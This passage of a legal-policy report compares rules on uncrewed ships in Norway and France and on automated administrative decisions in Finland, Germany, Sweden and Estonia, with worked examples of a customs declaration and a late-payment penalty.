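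Seafarers have similar worries. In a 2026 study, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Tu.no's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* describes it as the largest study of its kind and sets out its 12 themes. The most general is that automation fails and needs people who can step in. Others concern backup systems, training, crew numbers and emergencies. Respondents asked, for example, who would evacuate the passengers, who would maintain the equipment and what would happen in a total blackout. Many worried most about losing their own skills. One wrote that crews were getting sluggish because they expected an alarm for everything.

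Such answers record the respondents' worries but don't measure how safe the ships are, and the respondents have jobs at stake. Still, an applicant must answer their practical questions about evacuation and maintenance before the last seafarer leaves. Some respondents also asked for long trials with people on board and a gradual introduction, which is roughly how the Maritime Authority has proceeded with Yara Birkeland.

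### The French category of maritime drone

France began by allowing trials of small craft, called drones, and of larger autonomous ships, under an order of May 2020. At the time an uncrewed craft had no legal status of its own, and an industry guide, Cluster Maritime Français' *Guide de bonnes pratiques relatives aux drones maritimes* (2020), explained how to apply to register one as a ship. In an evaluation, the government inspectorate CGEDD found an extremely lively drone business but little interest in autonomous ships.

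The government kept the two categories in Ordinance 2021-1330 of 13 October 2021 and implemented it by Decree 2024-461 of 22 May 2024. The details below are from the Council of State's *Draft decree laying down the procedures for implementing Order No 2021-1330* (2024), the version that the government's legal adviser examined that January. A maritime drone is a surface or underwater craft, operated remotely or by its own systems, that meets all of these conditions:

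- It has no personnel, passengers or cargo on board.
- It is more than 1 metre and less than 16 metres long.
- Its maximum speed is 20 knots or less.
- Its kinetic energy is below 300 kilojoules.
- Its gross tonnage is below 100.

The energy limit is the most restrictive one for a fast craft. A drone travelling at 20 knots can weigh at most about 5.7 tonnes. At 10 knots it could weigh four times as much, because kinetic energy increases with the square of the speed. The limit equals the energy of a 1.5-tonne car at 72 km/h, which gives some idea of how severe a collision the drafters were willing to accept.

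Norway's Reach Remote vessels would be too long to count as drones under French law, and a drone may not carry freight. Vessels that are too long or carry freight remain ships, and the French government chose to amend the 1984 decree on ship safety for them. The Commission centrale de sécurité reviewed the proposed amendment in *Projet de modification du décret n°84-810* (2023).

For drones, France moved the master's duty to a new role, the "maritime drone captain", who has command and is responsible for the voyage. The captain must meet the conditions for being an operator, and commands any other operators. An operator is a natural person who either steers the drone remotely or, when it runs automatically, monitors its course and can change it "at any time". The operator must be able to communicate with nearby vessels and the authorities. The operator has to keep watching, unlike Germany's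 technical supervisor for driverless vehicles, who may wait for a signal. The definition sets no limit on the number of drones per person, although coordinated fleets need a prior declaration.

Before registration, officials examine the documents and may inspect the drone and its remote operations centre, at the owner's expense. They reject the application if the drone poses a risk to maritime safety. Operators need a certificate and the manufacturer's training, and anyone who operates a drone without them faces a fine.

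Where drones may sail depends mainly on depth. A drone needs authorisation from the state's representative at sea to navigate below the surface, and two months without a reply count as a refusal, whereas silence counts as consent under Britain's permit scheme for driverless taxis. In ports and within 500 metres of them, drones must stay on the surface with their markings visible unless the port authority expressly allows otherwise. Military drones with fixed weapons must stay in territorial waters until the French navy or a foreign one begins to test or use them.

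The decree left the rules on equipment to a ministerial order, which was still a draft when France notified it to the European Commission in December 2025, 19 months after the decree. The draft from the maritime affairs directorate (DGAMPA), *Order issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461 of 22 May 2024* (2025), covers equipment on board and ashore, duplicates of critical equipment and a test phase, and it allows derogations.

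### Liability, rescue and foreign ports

If a master ashore who is overseeing three ships misses a warning and one of the ships kills a fisherman, prosecutors in either country can charge the master with negligent homicide, an offence that applies to anyone, at sea or in an office. It is harder to decide what a careful master would have noticed. Courts have long experience of judging officers on a bridge but very little of judging someone with three ships on one screen, and neither the Norwegian permission clause nor the French definition of a captain contains a standard. It is also unclear whether the older offences and duties of masters cover a person who is not on the ship.

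Norwegian and French law both oblige a master to help people in danger at sea unless doing so would seriously endanger the ship or those on board. On an uncrewed vessel only danger to the ship can excuse the master, who may therefore have to take risks with the hull that the master of a crewed ship could refuse. But a 10-metre drone has no deck where survivors could shelter. Its master can report the position, keep the craft nearby and call other ships. Whether this is enough will depend on how a court interprets the duty to do what is possible.

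Neither country's approval binds a foreign port. The Norwegian permission covers only specified Norwegian waters, and French registration gives a drone a flag and a number but does not oblige other countries to admit it. In September 2025 the French drone DriX O-16 sailed almost 1,100 miles from La Ciotat to Portugal in six days, largely autonomously. BoatNews' *Marine drones and pleasure boats* raises the question of which priority rules apply when a yacht meets such a craft. IMO's MASS Code is of little help because it was written for large cargo ships. An operator planning a similar international voyage has to ask each coastal country along the route what it will accept.

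## Finland's 2023 rules on automated administrative decisions

Finnish agencies were automating decisions before parliament passed a general law on the practice, which took effect on 1 May 2023. In 2022 Finnish Customs made about 3.6 million decisions, 96% of its total, by computer and without an official checking them. The tax authority and Kela, the Social Insurance Institution, were also deciding cases by computer. The few statutes that allowed this were narrow, such as one on grants for tending young forest.

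Before the reform, Finnish law mostly implied that a human must make administrative decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act of 2003, which governs how authorities handle cases, has no sentence stating that an official must decide. Its drafters took that for granted, according to the Finnish Government's bill for the reform, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022). Provisions in Finlex's translation of the Act, *Administrative law* (2003), reflect this assumption. For example, section 44 requires a decision to name a person who can give further information, and section 28 disqualifies an official whose close relative is a party to the case.

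### The constitutional objections

In 2018 and 2019 the Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, considered four bills that would have let particular agencies make decisions automatically. It found that none of them defined precisely enough which decisions a computer could make. The committee asked for a study of general legislation and told the government not to propose more rules for single agencies in the meantime.

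The two officials who oversee the legality of public administration then examined the automated systems already in use. In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found the tax authority's automated procedure unlawful because no precise statute supported it. In April 2021 the Chancellor of Justice found that Kela also lacked the legal basis that the constitution and Article 22 of the GDPR require for automated decisions.

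Accountability, which section 118 of the constitution requires, was the hardest objection to meet. Criminal liability for acts in office falls only on human beings, not on the authority itself. An official commits an offence by breaching a duty laid down in a provision or order, intentionally or negligently, unless the breach is minor. No statute gave anyone a defined duty towards an automated system, and four attempts to find a responsible person failed:

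- An immigration bill relied on the experts who decide the system's rules and can change them. In 2018 the committee found this indirect liability insufficient.
- A later version named the agency's director general, which the committee called artificial in 2019.
- The tax authority had "process owners", who were in charge of instructions, planning and development. The Deputy Ombudsman found the internal rule on their role too general to show what they were liable for.
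- Kela argued that its documentation always identified a responsible unit and employee. The Chancellor replied that the chain from that employee's act to a wrong decision could be so long that nobody would ever be held liable in practice.

Compensation caused less difficulty because a public body can be liable for a faulty decision even if nobody can trace the fault to a particular employee.

The government concluded that the law had to create the missing duties. If a statute requires a particular official to check the rules or monitor the results, that work is an official act for which the official can be held accountable.

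### When a computer may decide

The Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, passed the reform in February 2023. The adopted text, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* (2022), adds chapter 8 b to the Administrative Procedure Act and chapter 6 a to the Information Management Act, which regulates how authorities handle data. Chapter 8 b permits automated decisions, and chapter 6 a sets out the duties of the people responsible for the system.

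Under section 53 e, an authority may decide a matter automatically, meaning that no natural person checks and approves the decision, in two situations:

- The matter contains nothing that requires case-by-case consideration.
- It does contain such points, but an official has already assessed them.

The test applies to the individual matter and not to the statute as a whole. Suppose a benefit law accepts late applications if there is a "special reason" for the delay. The computer can decide an application that arrives on time, because nobody has to interpret those words. A late application needs an official to judge the reason, after which the computer may complete the decision. (Germany, Sweden and Estonia draw the line differently.)

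Parliament changed the government's wording, which barred automated decisions in matters containing points that, *in the authority's prior consideration*, would need individual treatment. The Constitutional Law Committee noticed that an automated decision would then be lawful as long as the authority had considered the question beforehand, however much discretion the case involved. In *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp* (2022), the Eduskunta's Administration Committee moved the prior-consideration requirement to a separate sentence of the provision. The authority must still work out in advance which cases may need judgment and how to interpret the law, but if it gets this wrong, it cannot defend the decision by pointing to its own earlier assessment.

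In practice, the criterion limits automation to formulaic decisions. After consultation, the government dropped a proposed explicit ban on automated penalties, arguing that most penalties already fail the criterion because an official must weigh proportionality. Purely formulaic penalties can still be automated, but Customs leaves all sanctions to officials.

The computer must also follow "processing rules", which the Information Management Act defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to control automatic processing. These rules must be based on the applicable law and the authority's prior consideration.

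Parliament also rewrote a more specific requirement in the Land Code so that the National Land Survey could continue making automated decisions. Under the new text, a registration lawyer must decide a land registration matter if it is extensive, open to interpretation or otherwise difficult.

### Review and notice

Section 53 f allows an authority to automate a decision only if the recipient can ask the same authority, free of charge, to reconsider the whole decision. Another authority may reconsider it if both belong to the same data controller under the GDPR. The usual deadline for a request is 30 days. Section 53 e bars authorities from deciding these requests automatically, so a person must review them.

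The right to review must come from another statute, not from this condition, and where no statute grants it, the authority may not automate refusals. The Administration Committee treated review as the human intervention that the GDPR expects, so Finland's main "suitable measure" under Article 22 is a person who looks at the case after the decision.

The review condition has two exceptions. An authority need not offer review if the decision grants the applicant's claim and the claim concerns no other party. The condition also protects only natural persons, so an authority may refuse a company's application automatically without offering review, although other statutes may provide for review.

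Under section 53 g, the decision must state that it was automated and where to find the authority's decision to deploy the system. Automated decisions no longer have to name a contact person, but must instead give a contact point for the system. If the authority issues no written decision, it must give the person concerned the same information in another way, along with the data the outcome is based on.

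The applicant receives all this information only at the end of the process. The Administration Committee also wanted people to be told at the start that a computer might decide their case and how to bring it before a human being. It did not add this to the Act because the GDPR already regulates advance information. Customs informs people as they begin to fill in a declaration.

### The officials behind the system

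Chapter 6 a gives the authority a series of tasks. The official text is in *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), published in the Finnish statute book (Suomen säädöskokoelma).

1. The authority records who is responsible for what and documents the processing rules. The documents must show how the procedure avoids discrimination, how it investigates a case and hears the applicant, and how it gives reasons. A person whose job is to check their legality approves them.
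2. Before deployment, and whenever the procedure changes, the authority ensures that it matches the documents. A named person is responsible for this quality assurance.
3. The authority issues a deployment decision, which gives the legal grounds, the supporting documents, the starting date and the decision-maker. It publishes this decision on its website and issues a new one if a change means assessing the conditions again.
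4. Once the system is running, the authority monitors whether its decisions are correct. If it finds an error that could affect an outcome, it must act without delay and document the error, its effects and the remedy. A named person is responsible for this too.
5. For at least five years after each decision, the authority must be able to show which rules produced it and at which stages a person took part.

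Section 28 g extends the criminal liability of civil servants, except for removal from office, to other public employees who do this work.

These duties answer much of the constitutional objection. A prosecutor would not have to trace a fault through the software to one applicant's refusal, but only show that the responsible person never monitored the results and that the breach was not minor. The Chancellor's long chain of causes therefore matters less, though the harm done still helps determine whether a breach is minor. If everybody did their job carefully and the system still refused someone wrongly, no official is held responsible for that refusal. This gap is smaller than it looks, because a careful official who makes an honest mistake by hand is not held responsible either.

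The Constitutional Law Committee accepted this model on condition that parliament clarified draft chapter 6 a, which it considered vaguely worded and too full of technical detail. Municipalities had also complained, and their association thought lighter rules would satisfy the constitution.

The government's bill obliged authorities to test a system with suitable methods and test data. The Administration Committee replaced this with the general duty to assure quality, which leaves the method to the authority. The resulting Act is easier to apply, but an applicant harmed by an untested system can't point to a duty to test. Comparing the system with its documents also won't reveal errors in the documents themselves. If the documented rule is based on a misreading of the statute, a system that follows it will pass, and only the person who approved the documents can catch the mistake.

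The student who lost a tax deduction because a computer ignored his military service would be better off today. The authority would tell him that a computer had made the decision, and he could get an official to reconsider it. Section 28 f would also require the authority to take technical measures to keep the data it uses accurate and up to date. Other people with the same problem would still depend on the older rules for correcting decisions. Under section 50 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority "may" revoke a wrong decision, and the person normally has to consent to a correction that disadvantages them.

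Systems already in use had 18 months to comply, until 31 October 2024. Kela had objected to applying the new duties to existing systems at all.

### A lamp from outside the EU

Customs, the transport and communications agency Traficom and the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) publish accounts of how they sort cases between automated and human handling. Traficom decides a case automatically unless something in the information or the grounds needs separate investigation, in which case an official takes over. The same applies to matters the agency itself has opened. People handle every request for review. PRH assesses in advance which factors allow or prevent automation, and bases its rules on legislation or "established decisional practice".

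Finnish Customs publishes enough detail to follow one case. Suppose a man in Oulu orders a lamp from a shop outside the EU and files the import declaration himself. The facts below determine who decides the case.

| What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The declaration is in order and neither a risk criterion nor a random check selects it | The system releases the lamp and issues the clearance decision, with any duty and tax |
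| A risk criterion or a random check selects the declaration | An official examines it |
| Customs does not accept the declared details | An official, after hearing the man |
| He asks to withdraw the declaration before clearance | The system may grant or refuse |
| He leaves the matter unfinished until the time limit expires | The system invalidates the declaration |
| He asks for review and sends new evidence | The system if it grants his claim, otherwise an official |

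For example, one risk criterion might be a price far below the usual one, and he might declare €20 for a designer lamp. The system only has to detect that the price meets the criterion and pass the file on, without checking whether €20 is right. The official can ask for the invoice, and if she finds that he paid €200, he gets a chance to comment before she decides. An investigation like this is case-by-case consideration, so the computer could not lawfully decide the case.

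An automated system can sometimes complete a case after an official has assessed it, which is the second situation in section 53 e. In the unit that corrects customs decisions, for example, an official may assess a case and send the customer a proposal. If the customer accepts it or does not reply in time, the system may confirm the decision as proposed.

Customs mostly automates decisions that grant what people claimed. This avoids most of the legal difficulty, because section 53 f doesn't require a review in those cases. It gives less protection to people who make mistakes in their own declarations. If someone types €2,000 instead of €200, the system may accept the declaration and charge them far too much, but in law it has granted their claim. Customs normally allows them to ask for a review, but they have to notice the mistake first.

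Two rows in the table fit the general rules less easily. A customer whose declaration lapses through inactivity has no right to a review, though Customs points out that the customer can file a new one. That is a practical remedy while the goods are waiting, but section 53 f requires a review or something equivalent, and it is arguable whether a new declaration is equivalent. The automated review is an express exception to the general rules. Since January 2024 the Customs Act has allowed the system to decide a request for review in the customer's favour, while an official must still make any refusal. This does little harm to customers, because they go without a human reviewer only when the decision favours them.

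### What falls outside the rules

Chapter 8 b does not mention artificial intelligence, but its definition of processing rules excludes much of it. A model that learns from past decisions applies patterns that no person drew up in advance, and the Administration Committee noted that the definition rules out learning systems in practice. A model that stops learning before deployment also seems to be excluded, since nobody wrote the rules it applies. In the consultation on the bill, some respondents welcomed the exclusion and others thought the law should not exclude AI. Customs and Traficom state that they do not use learning AI for automated decisions.

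The definition is less clear about rules that a language model drafts from the statute and an official then corrects and approves. Its purpose is to make a person answerable for every rule, so a real check by the official ought to be enough, but its wording requires a person to have drawn up the rules.

The exclusion does not apply when an official makes the final decision. If software prepares a draft and an official checks and approves it, the decision is not automated in the sense of chapter 8 b. PRH also uses automation in this way. In such cases the authority needs no deployment decision, no named person for quality and no notice to the applicant under these chapters, and it may use learning AI for the draft. Data protection law still applies, as do general duties such as investigating the case, hearing the applicant and giving reasons.

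So the border depends on how much the official does. According to the government's bill, the official must go through the substance and correctness of the decision with the care that the constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act require. A purely formal approval does not take the case outside chapter 8 b. An official who approves 300 drafts a day unread is therefore producing automated decisions, and without a deployment decision they are unlawful. The principle is sound but hard to enforce, because the duty to record where a person took part covers only procedures that the authority already classes as automated. (How often officials follow a machine's draft is an empirical question with its own literature.)

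The rules cover only the act that concludes a matter. They do not cover software used to receive applications, gather information or hear the applicant, unless it is part of an automated decision procedure. The Constitutional Law Committee suggested considering general rules for these stages, and the Administration Committee replied that it knew of no urgent need for them. It can also be unclear whether the rules cover a register entry, because some entries are decisions and others only carry out a decision. Each authority has to work out which are which.

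### Who notices the mistakes

Esko and Koulu (2023) read all the statements that authorities and organisations submitted while the ministries were drafting the reform, to find out how the statements described the citizens subject to automated decisions. In *Imaginaries of better administration*, they identified four visions of digital administration: understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible.

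*Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, a University of Helsinki account of the research, reports that the citizen's view was conspicuously absent. Most statements approached the subject from the authorities' side, focusing on good governance and the benefits of automation, with little expectation that citizens would understand the technology. The researchers concluded that the process in effect aimed to keep existing systems running, and that hardly anybody criticised it. Koulu said the missing question was "What if we didn't digitalise everything?"

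The study describes the debate but doesn't measure how the systems treat people. Public consultations attract agencies and organisations, so the absence of citizens may reflect the method as much as Finnish views on automation. Parliament later heard a taxpayers' association and received a statement from a child welfare organisation. The history does support the conclusion about existing systems, since the Deputy Ombudsman had found one of them unlawful more than three years before the new law.

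Their other argument concerns what happens after a decision. Errors come to light through complaints, which usually have to come from the people affected. Someone who doesn't understand how a decision was made may not realise it is wrong. People also tend to trust computers, which could make them less likely to question a tax decision. If fewer people complain as systems become more complex, faults will stay hidden.

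Chapter 6 a takes some of this burden off citizens, because the authority must monitor its decisions whether or not anybody complains. Customs, for instance, sends some cases that could be automated to officials as a check. However, the Act does not set a minimum sample, require outside approval before deployment or oblige the authority to publish how many errors it finds. Compensation law adds to the burden on citizens, because a person who, without a valid reason, fails to appeal against a wrong decision cannot recover a loss that an appeal would have prevented. Esko and Koulu's worry is justified for errors that look plausible, such as a benefit that is slightly too low, since an applicant has little reason to question them and a small sample may miss them.

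The notice under section 53 g helps applicants only a little. They learn from it that the decision was automated and where to find the deployment decision, but someone who has lost €30 a month is unlikely to read that document. A plain statement of the figures used would be more useful, and the duty to give reasons should result in one if the authority writes its templates well.

### The study of AI in administrative procedure

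Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government has promised to enable automated decisions made with AI. On 10 December 2025 the Finnish Ministry of Justice set up a preliminary study (*Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä*, 2025). The study is to determine the legal conditions for using AI at every stage of a case, from the application to the final decision, and which statutes would have to change. It includes the preparatory stages that chapter 8 b leaves out.

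The ministry starts from the view that current law allows automation based on predefined rules but not decisions by an AI system that works more or less autonomously. The study will test AI against the constitutional provisions that stalled the earlier bills, including those on equality, good administration and the accountability of officials, and against the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. It draws on examples of use from the authorities. Demand may be modest, because an earlier finance ministry project found that few authorities had yet raised concrete needs for AI in decisions. The study also compares other European countries. In March 2026 a specialist at the ministry wrote to Estonia's justice ministry with questions about its bill on automated decisions (Meritähti, 2026).

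An interim report on progress and the examples collected is due by the end of 2026, and the ministry had announced no findings by early December. The project runs until 31 December 2027. After a consultation on its conclusions, the ministry will decide whether to start drafting legislation, so a Finnish statute that lets AI decide cases is unlikely before 2028.

Authorities may be able to use AI for official advice sooner than for decisions. The 2023 reform allowed them to advise people by chatbot if they checked the content beforehand, told users they were talking to a machine and offered contact with a person. A new bill, the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta*, is meant to promote the use of AI for such advice but does not cover decisions. Authorities would have to ensure that the advice is lawful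 before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The Finnish Government (2026) intends the change to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible after that.

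## Discretionary decisions in Germany, Sweden and Estonia

In Finland a computer may decide a case only if nothing in it needs individual consideration. Germany, Sweden and Estonia have addressed the narrower question of whether a computer may decide when the statute leaves the authority a choice. Germany's general law does not allow this, while Sweden's allows it unconditionally. Estonia passed its rule in June 2026, six years after first planning one, and allows it where a statute for the particular field provides for it.

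A statute can leave room for judgment in the outcome or in the conditions that lead to it. "The agency may charge a penalty" gives the agency discretion over the outcome. "The agency shall charge a penalty unless the payer had a good reason" gives it no discretion, because the outcome follows once somebody has decided what counts as a good reason. That decision still takes judgment, because "good reason" is an undefined legal concept. The Estonian bill was changed over this distinction in its last month in parliament.

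### Germany's exclusion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment".

Section 35a does not permit any automated decisions by itself, because another law must specify which decisions may be automated. The Road Traffic Act does this for online vehicle registration, provided that the program can only grant the application as made or refuse it.

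German courts normally review in full how an authority has interpreted an undefined legal concept, as if they were deciding the case themselves. The authority has a margin of assessment only in a few fields, such as examination marks and the appraisal of civil servants, where courts accept that the examiner or superior is better placed to judge. So the wording of section 35a excludes examination marks from full automation, but not every decision that depends on a "good reason".

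Germany excludes discretionary decisions from full automation because of how its law treats discretion. Section 40 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority with discretion to use it in line with its purpose, and an authority that fails to recognise that it has a choice makes a legal error even if the outcome would have been acceptable. A program that always gives the same answer to the same inputs seems to make this error routinely.

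But section 35a is ordinary statutory law, and more specific federal statutes take precedence over it. The Fiscal Code and the Social Code have their own clauses on automated decisions, which don't mention discretion. They allow automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in the free-text field of the tax return, which takes the point raised there out of the automated procedure.

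Once a German decision qualifies for automation, the person affected has few procedural protections. The authority may skip the hearing when it issues decisions with automatic equipment, and it may leave out the reasons if the circumstances don't call for them. The decision doesn't need an official's signature or name. These exceptions are older than section 35a and come from a time when computers mostly printed what officials had decided. When the legislature added section 35a, it included one safeguard, which requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and that the automated procedure would have missed.

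### Sweden's clause

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows decisions to be made by one official alone, by several together or automatically. It sets no authorisation condition and makes no exception for discretionary decisions, so a Swedish agency needs no further statute before it automates. Municipal councils and committees, however, could delegate decisions only to people until parliament amended the Swedish Local Government Act in 2022. This was the same obstacle to automation as in Finland's Local Government Act.

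This is a permission clause without conditions, so an applicant's protection has to come from the rest of the Act, which applies to automated and human decisions alike:

- Before deciding, the authority must show the party the material that matters and give them time to comment, unless this is obviously unnecessary (section 25).
- A party who wants to give information orally may do so unless it seems unnecessary (section 24).
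- A decision that affects someone more than trivially must normally come with reasons (section 32).
- The authority must change a decision that is obviously wrong in an essential respect, if it can do so quickly and simply and without harm to a party (section 38).

None of these provisions requires a person to reconsider an automated decision. The Act also does not require the authority to disclose that a decision was automated, although data protection law may. The provisions may not qualify as the "suitable measures" that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, because the Swedish legislature wrote them for all decisions, not to compensate for the absence of a human official.

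One advantage of the Swedish approach is that no one has to classify a statute as discretionary or not before writing a program. But it leaves that judgment to the agency, and if the agency automates a decision it should have weighed case by case, it learns of the mistake only when someone appeals.

### Estonia's courts and the forest permits

Estonia, like Finland, began automating decisions before legislating on the practice. Its systems calculate tax refunds and award child benefit without an official's involvement. According to Pilving and Mikiver's *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020), parliament authorised automated decisions in 2019 for tax administration, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, and the government planned a broader bill for June 2020. (A kratt is a creature from Estonian folklore that does its master's work, and the government uses the word for AI.) Bill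 634 SE, which followed, lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2023.

The lack of a general rule did not stop automation in Estonia, because the courts accepted automated decisions. When people challenged these decisions, the authorities argued that the software was a means of exercising State power, not a separate body. Nyman-Metcalf (2026), in *Estonia*, reports substantial case law confirming that such decisions are lawful. The Chancellor of Justice, who reviews the legality of public administration, took the same view. In Finland, the overseers had asked which official was accountable and found nobody. Under the Estonian argument, no such official is needed, because the authority that runs the software has made the decision and must defend it.

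An authority that is responsible for its software is also responsible for what the software fails to consider, as Estonia's Supreme Court showed in its 2023 ruling on the Environmental Board's felling permits. According to slides for a talk in Kyiv by Ivo Pilving, who chairs the court's administrative law chamber, the Board issued tens of thousands of permits a year, some within seconds of the application. The disputed permits were for forest in a "green network", an area that a spatial plan sets aside to connect natural habitats. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting it, so the Board had broad discretion over what to allow there. The system was not programmed to consider the green network, so it approved the felling.

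The court declared the permits unlawful. It held that an automated decision is an administrative act subject to the same general principles as any other, and that a system that ignores the requirements of the area is incomplete. A felling permit approved by an official who had not looked at the plan would have been unlawful for the same reason. Under the judgment, an instruction missing from the code counts as a failure to consider something relevant in every permit that the gap affects. The judgment does not establish that a machine cannot exercise discretion.

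The Board could have met this objection by writing rules for green networks into the system, or by sending those applications to an official and automating the rest. The second option is close to what Finland's statute requires.

### The bill changes three times

In 2025 Estonia's justice ministry published a new draft that let computers make discretionary decisions too. According to *Riigi plaan*, a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the ministry's practical examples were penalties for late tax payments and overdue library books. Under the draft, a program could decide whether to demand a penalty from a late payer and how much of it, as officials had done until then.

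The University of Tartu's law faculty responded to the draft in February 2026. Its opinion, *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026), objects that the ministry's explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to the bill's significant effects on fundamental rights. The faculty also noted that the ministry had asked for comments at the end of the year, in the middle of the examination period.

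Ministers discussed the same problem and narrowed the bill before they sent it to parliament. A new second paragraph in section 7¹ of the Administrative Procedure Act would have required a special Act to permit automation wherever the legal basis gave discretion or contained an undefined legal concept. This was stricter than Germany's rule in one respect, because it covered every undefined concept and not just those with a margin of assessment.

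The conservative party Isamaa wanted a ban with no exceptions for either. Its member Helir-Valdor Seeder told the constitutional committee on 2 June that a human, not a machine, must make discretionary decisions, according to minutes published by Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu (2026). Illimar Pärnamägi, head of the ministry's public law division, replied that most administrative acts probably involve discretion or undefined concepts, so a ban would rule out automating most of them. He admitted that nobody has statistics on this.

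The committee had also invited the Data Protection Inspectorate, the Chancellor of Justice, the association of municipalities and the University of Tartu to comment, but only the Supreme Court sent an opinion. Speaking for the court less than three years after the forestry judgment, Pilving, the chair of the chamber that deals with such cases, opposed a ban. He said that some elements of the decision on felling permits are already automated, that officials also follow instructions rather than decide from scratch, and that too strict a limit could slow innovation. He added that not every decision can be automated, and mentioned political decisions as a contrast.

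The ministry, by contrast, asked the committee to narrow the restriction by removing undefined legal concepts from it. Pärnamägi argued that such concepts are inherently open to interpretation and could block automation where it would work. On 4 June the committee accepted this request by six votes to none with one abstention, and rejected Isamaa's ban by six to one (Riigikogu, 2026). The approved wording allows a decision that requires discretion to be made without a person's direct intervention "in the cases and under the procedure" that a special Act lays down.

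Parliament passed bill 866 SE on 17 June by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions, according to the Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026).

Pärnamägi told the committee that the amendment solved the same problem as Isamaa's proposal, but less restrictively. That is true of discretion but not of undefined concepts, which the amendment leaves under the general permission for automated decisions. Applying terms such as "good reason", "hardship" and "public interest" can take as much judgment as choosing between outcomes. The ministry is right that many vague terms have settled meanings in practice, but its solution also allows automated decisions on terms whose meaning is unsettled. Finland's case-by-case criterion would have separated the two kinds of terms.

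### Hearing, reasons and a seal

Along with its restriction on discretion, Estonia grants procedural rights that apply to automated decisions generally. Section 7¹(3) gives people the right to personal contact with someone acting for the authority and the right to be heard. The bill originally gave these rights to a participant in the procedure "or" an applicant. The committee changed "or" to "and" so that the authority must offer a hearing to both and tell both about it.

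Margreth Adamson, an adviser at the ministry, told ERR that in a hearing before a negative decision, the authority would tell the person what it intends to do and give them some 10 to 14 days to object. If the person objected, the automated procedure would stop and an official would take over. The ministry accepted in its explanatory memorandum that a hearing may be unnecessary where the decision doesn't affect anyone's rights, for example when the authority updates its data. ERR also reports that authorities may make the automated procedure the default but may not compel people to use it.

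The English summary from Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, describes a notice explaining how the automated procedure works, so that people know why the authority decided as it did and how they can challenge the decision. The general duty to give reasons still applies. Under section 56 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the reasons for a discretionary decision must set out the considerations behind it, which is harder to automate than listing the data used. Nyman-Metcalf notes that anyone with an Estonian digital ID can inspect the open-source AI components in the government's code repository. This access will help a specialist preparing an appeal more than the person who received the decision.

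An automated decision is an administrative act, so the ordinary appeal rules apply. A person can file a challenge within the administration, normally within 30 days, or go to court. The time limit depends on when the authority made the decision known, which is why the Supreme Court focused on the electronic seal.

Estonian authorities sign electronic documents with a digital signature, which requires a person to enter a PIN, or in justified cases with only an e-seal, which ties the document to the institution and records the time. A rule requiring the digital signature would therefore be an implied human-intervention requirement. Automated decisions raise a further difficulty because many exist first as data, so the seal may show a later time than the decision. A motor vehicle tax decision, for example, counts as valid once its content, addressee, date and deadlines appear in the database,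 but the system creates and seals a document only when somebody downloads it.

The court wanted the seal written into the Act as a formal requirement. The ministry preferred the existing rules, pointing out that every decision must already state its date and that a false date is forgery. It had not assessed what automatic sealing would cost. The committee voted six to one for a compromise under which an automated decision must carry the e-seal unless the Act allows the authority to notify the person informally. This exception mostly covers decisions in the person's favour.

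### A penalty for paying late

Suppose a market gardener pays €400 a year for a permit to draw water from a river. This year he is in hospital and pays 40 days late, his second late payment in three years. The agency's program adds a 5% penalty when a payment is more than 30 days late and doubles it for a repeat, so he owes an extra €40. Whether the program may send the demand by itself depends on the country and on how the legislature worded the penalty clause.

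| Invented clause | Germany, section 35a | Sweden, section 28 | Estonia, 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The penalty is 1% of the sum for each month." | Yes, if a legal provision authorises it | Yes | Yes |
| "The penalty is 10% unless the payer had a good reason." | Yes on the wording, if a legal provision authorises it | Yes | Yes |
| "The agency may charge a penalty of up to 10%." | No, unless a more specific statute overrides section 35a | Yes | Only if a special Act provides for it |

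In Germany, an official has to make the decision under the clause with "may" and "up to 10%". The program can still calculate the €40 and draft the letter, and if the official signs without thinking, the gardener is no better off than if a machine had decided. If she does her job, she hears him first, learns about the hospital and can let him off.

In Sweden the program can make the decision. The agency might regard a hearing as obviously unnecessary because it already knows when the man paid, even though it doesn't know that he paid late because he was ill. He can ask the agency to change the decision, and he has three weeks to appeal. If the agency also processes his request automatically, no person is certain to consider his illness until the €40 dispute reaches a judge.

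In Estonia, without a special Act, an official must decide, as in Germany. If a special Act allows automation, the program notifies him of the €40 charge and tells him that he can speak to an official. If he replies that he was in hospital, the automated procedure stops. If he is still in hospital when the letter arrives and doesn't reply, the system issues the demand under seal, and he has to challenge it later. An official who got no reply would probably have charged him too. The automated outcome is worse for him only if the official would have telephoned him or noticed something on the file.

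Under the bill as the government introduced it, the program would have needed a special Act to apply the "good reason" clause. Under the ministry's late amendment it doesn't, although the question is still whether a stay in hospital excuses the delay. An Estonian drafter who wants to automate a decision can now avoid the restriction by replacing "may waive the penalty" with "shall waive the penalty for a good reason".

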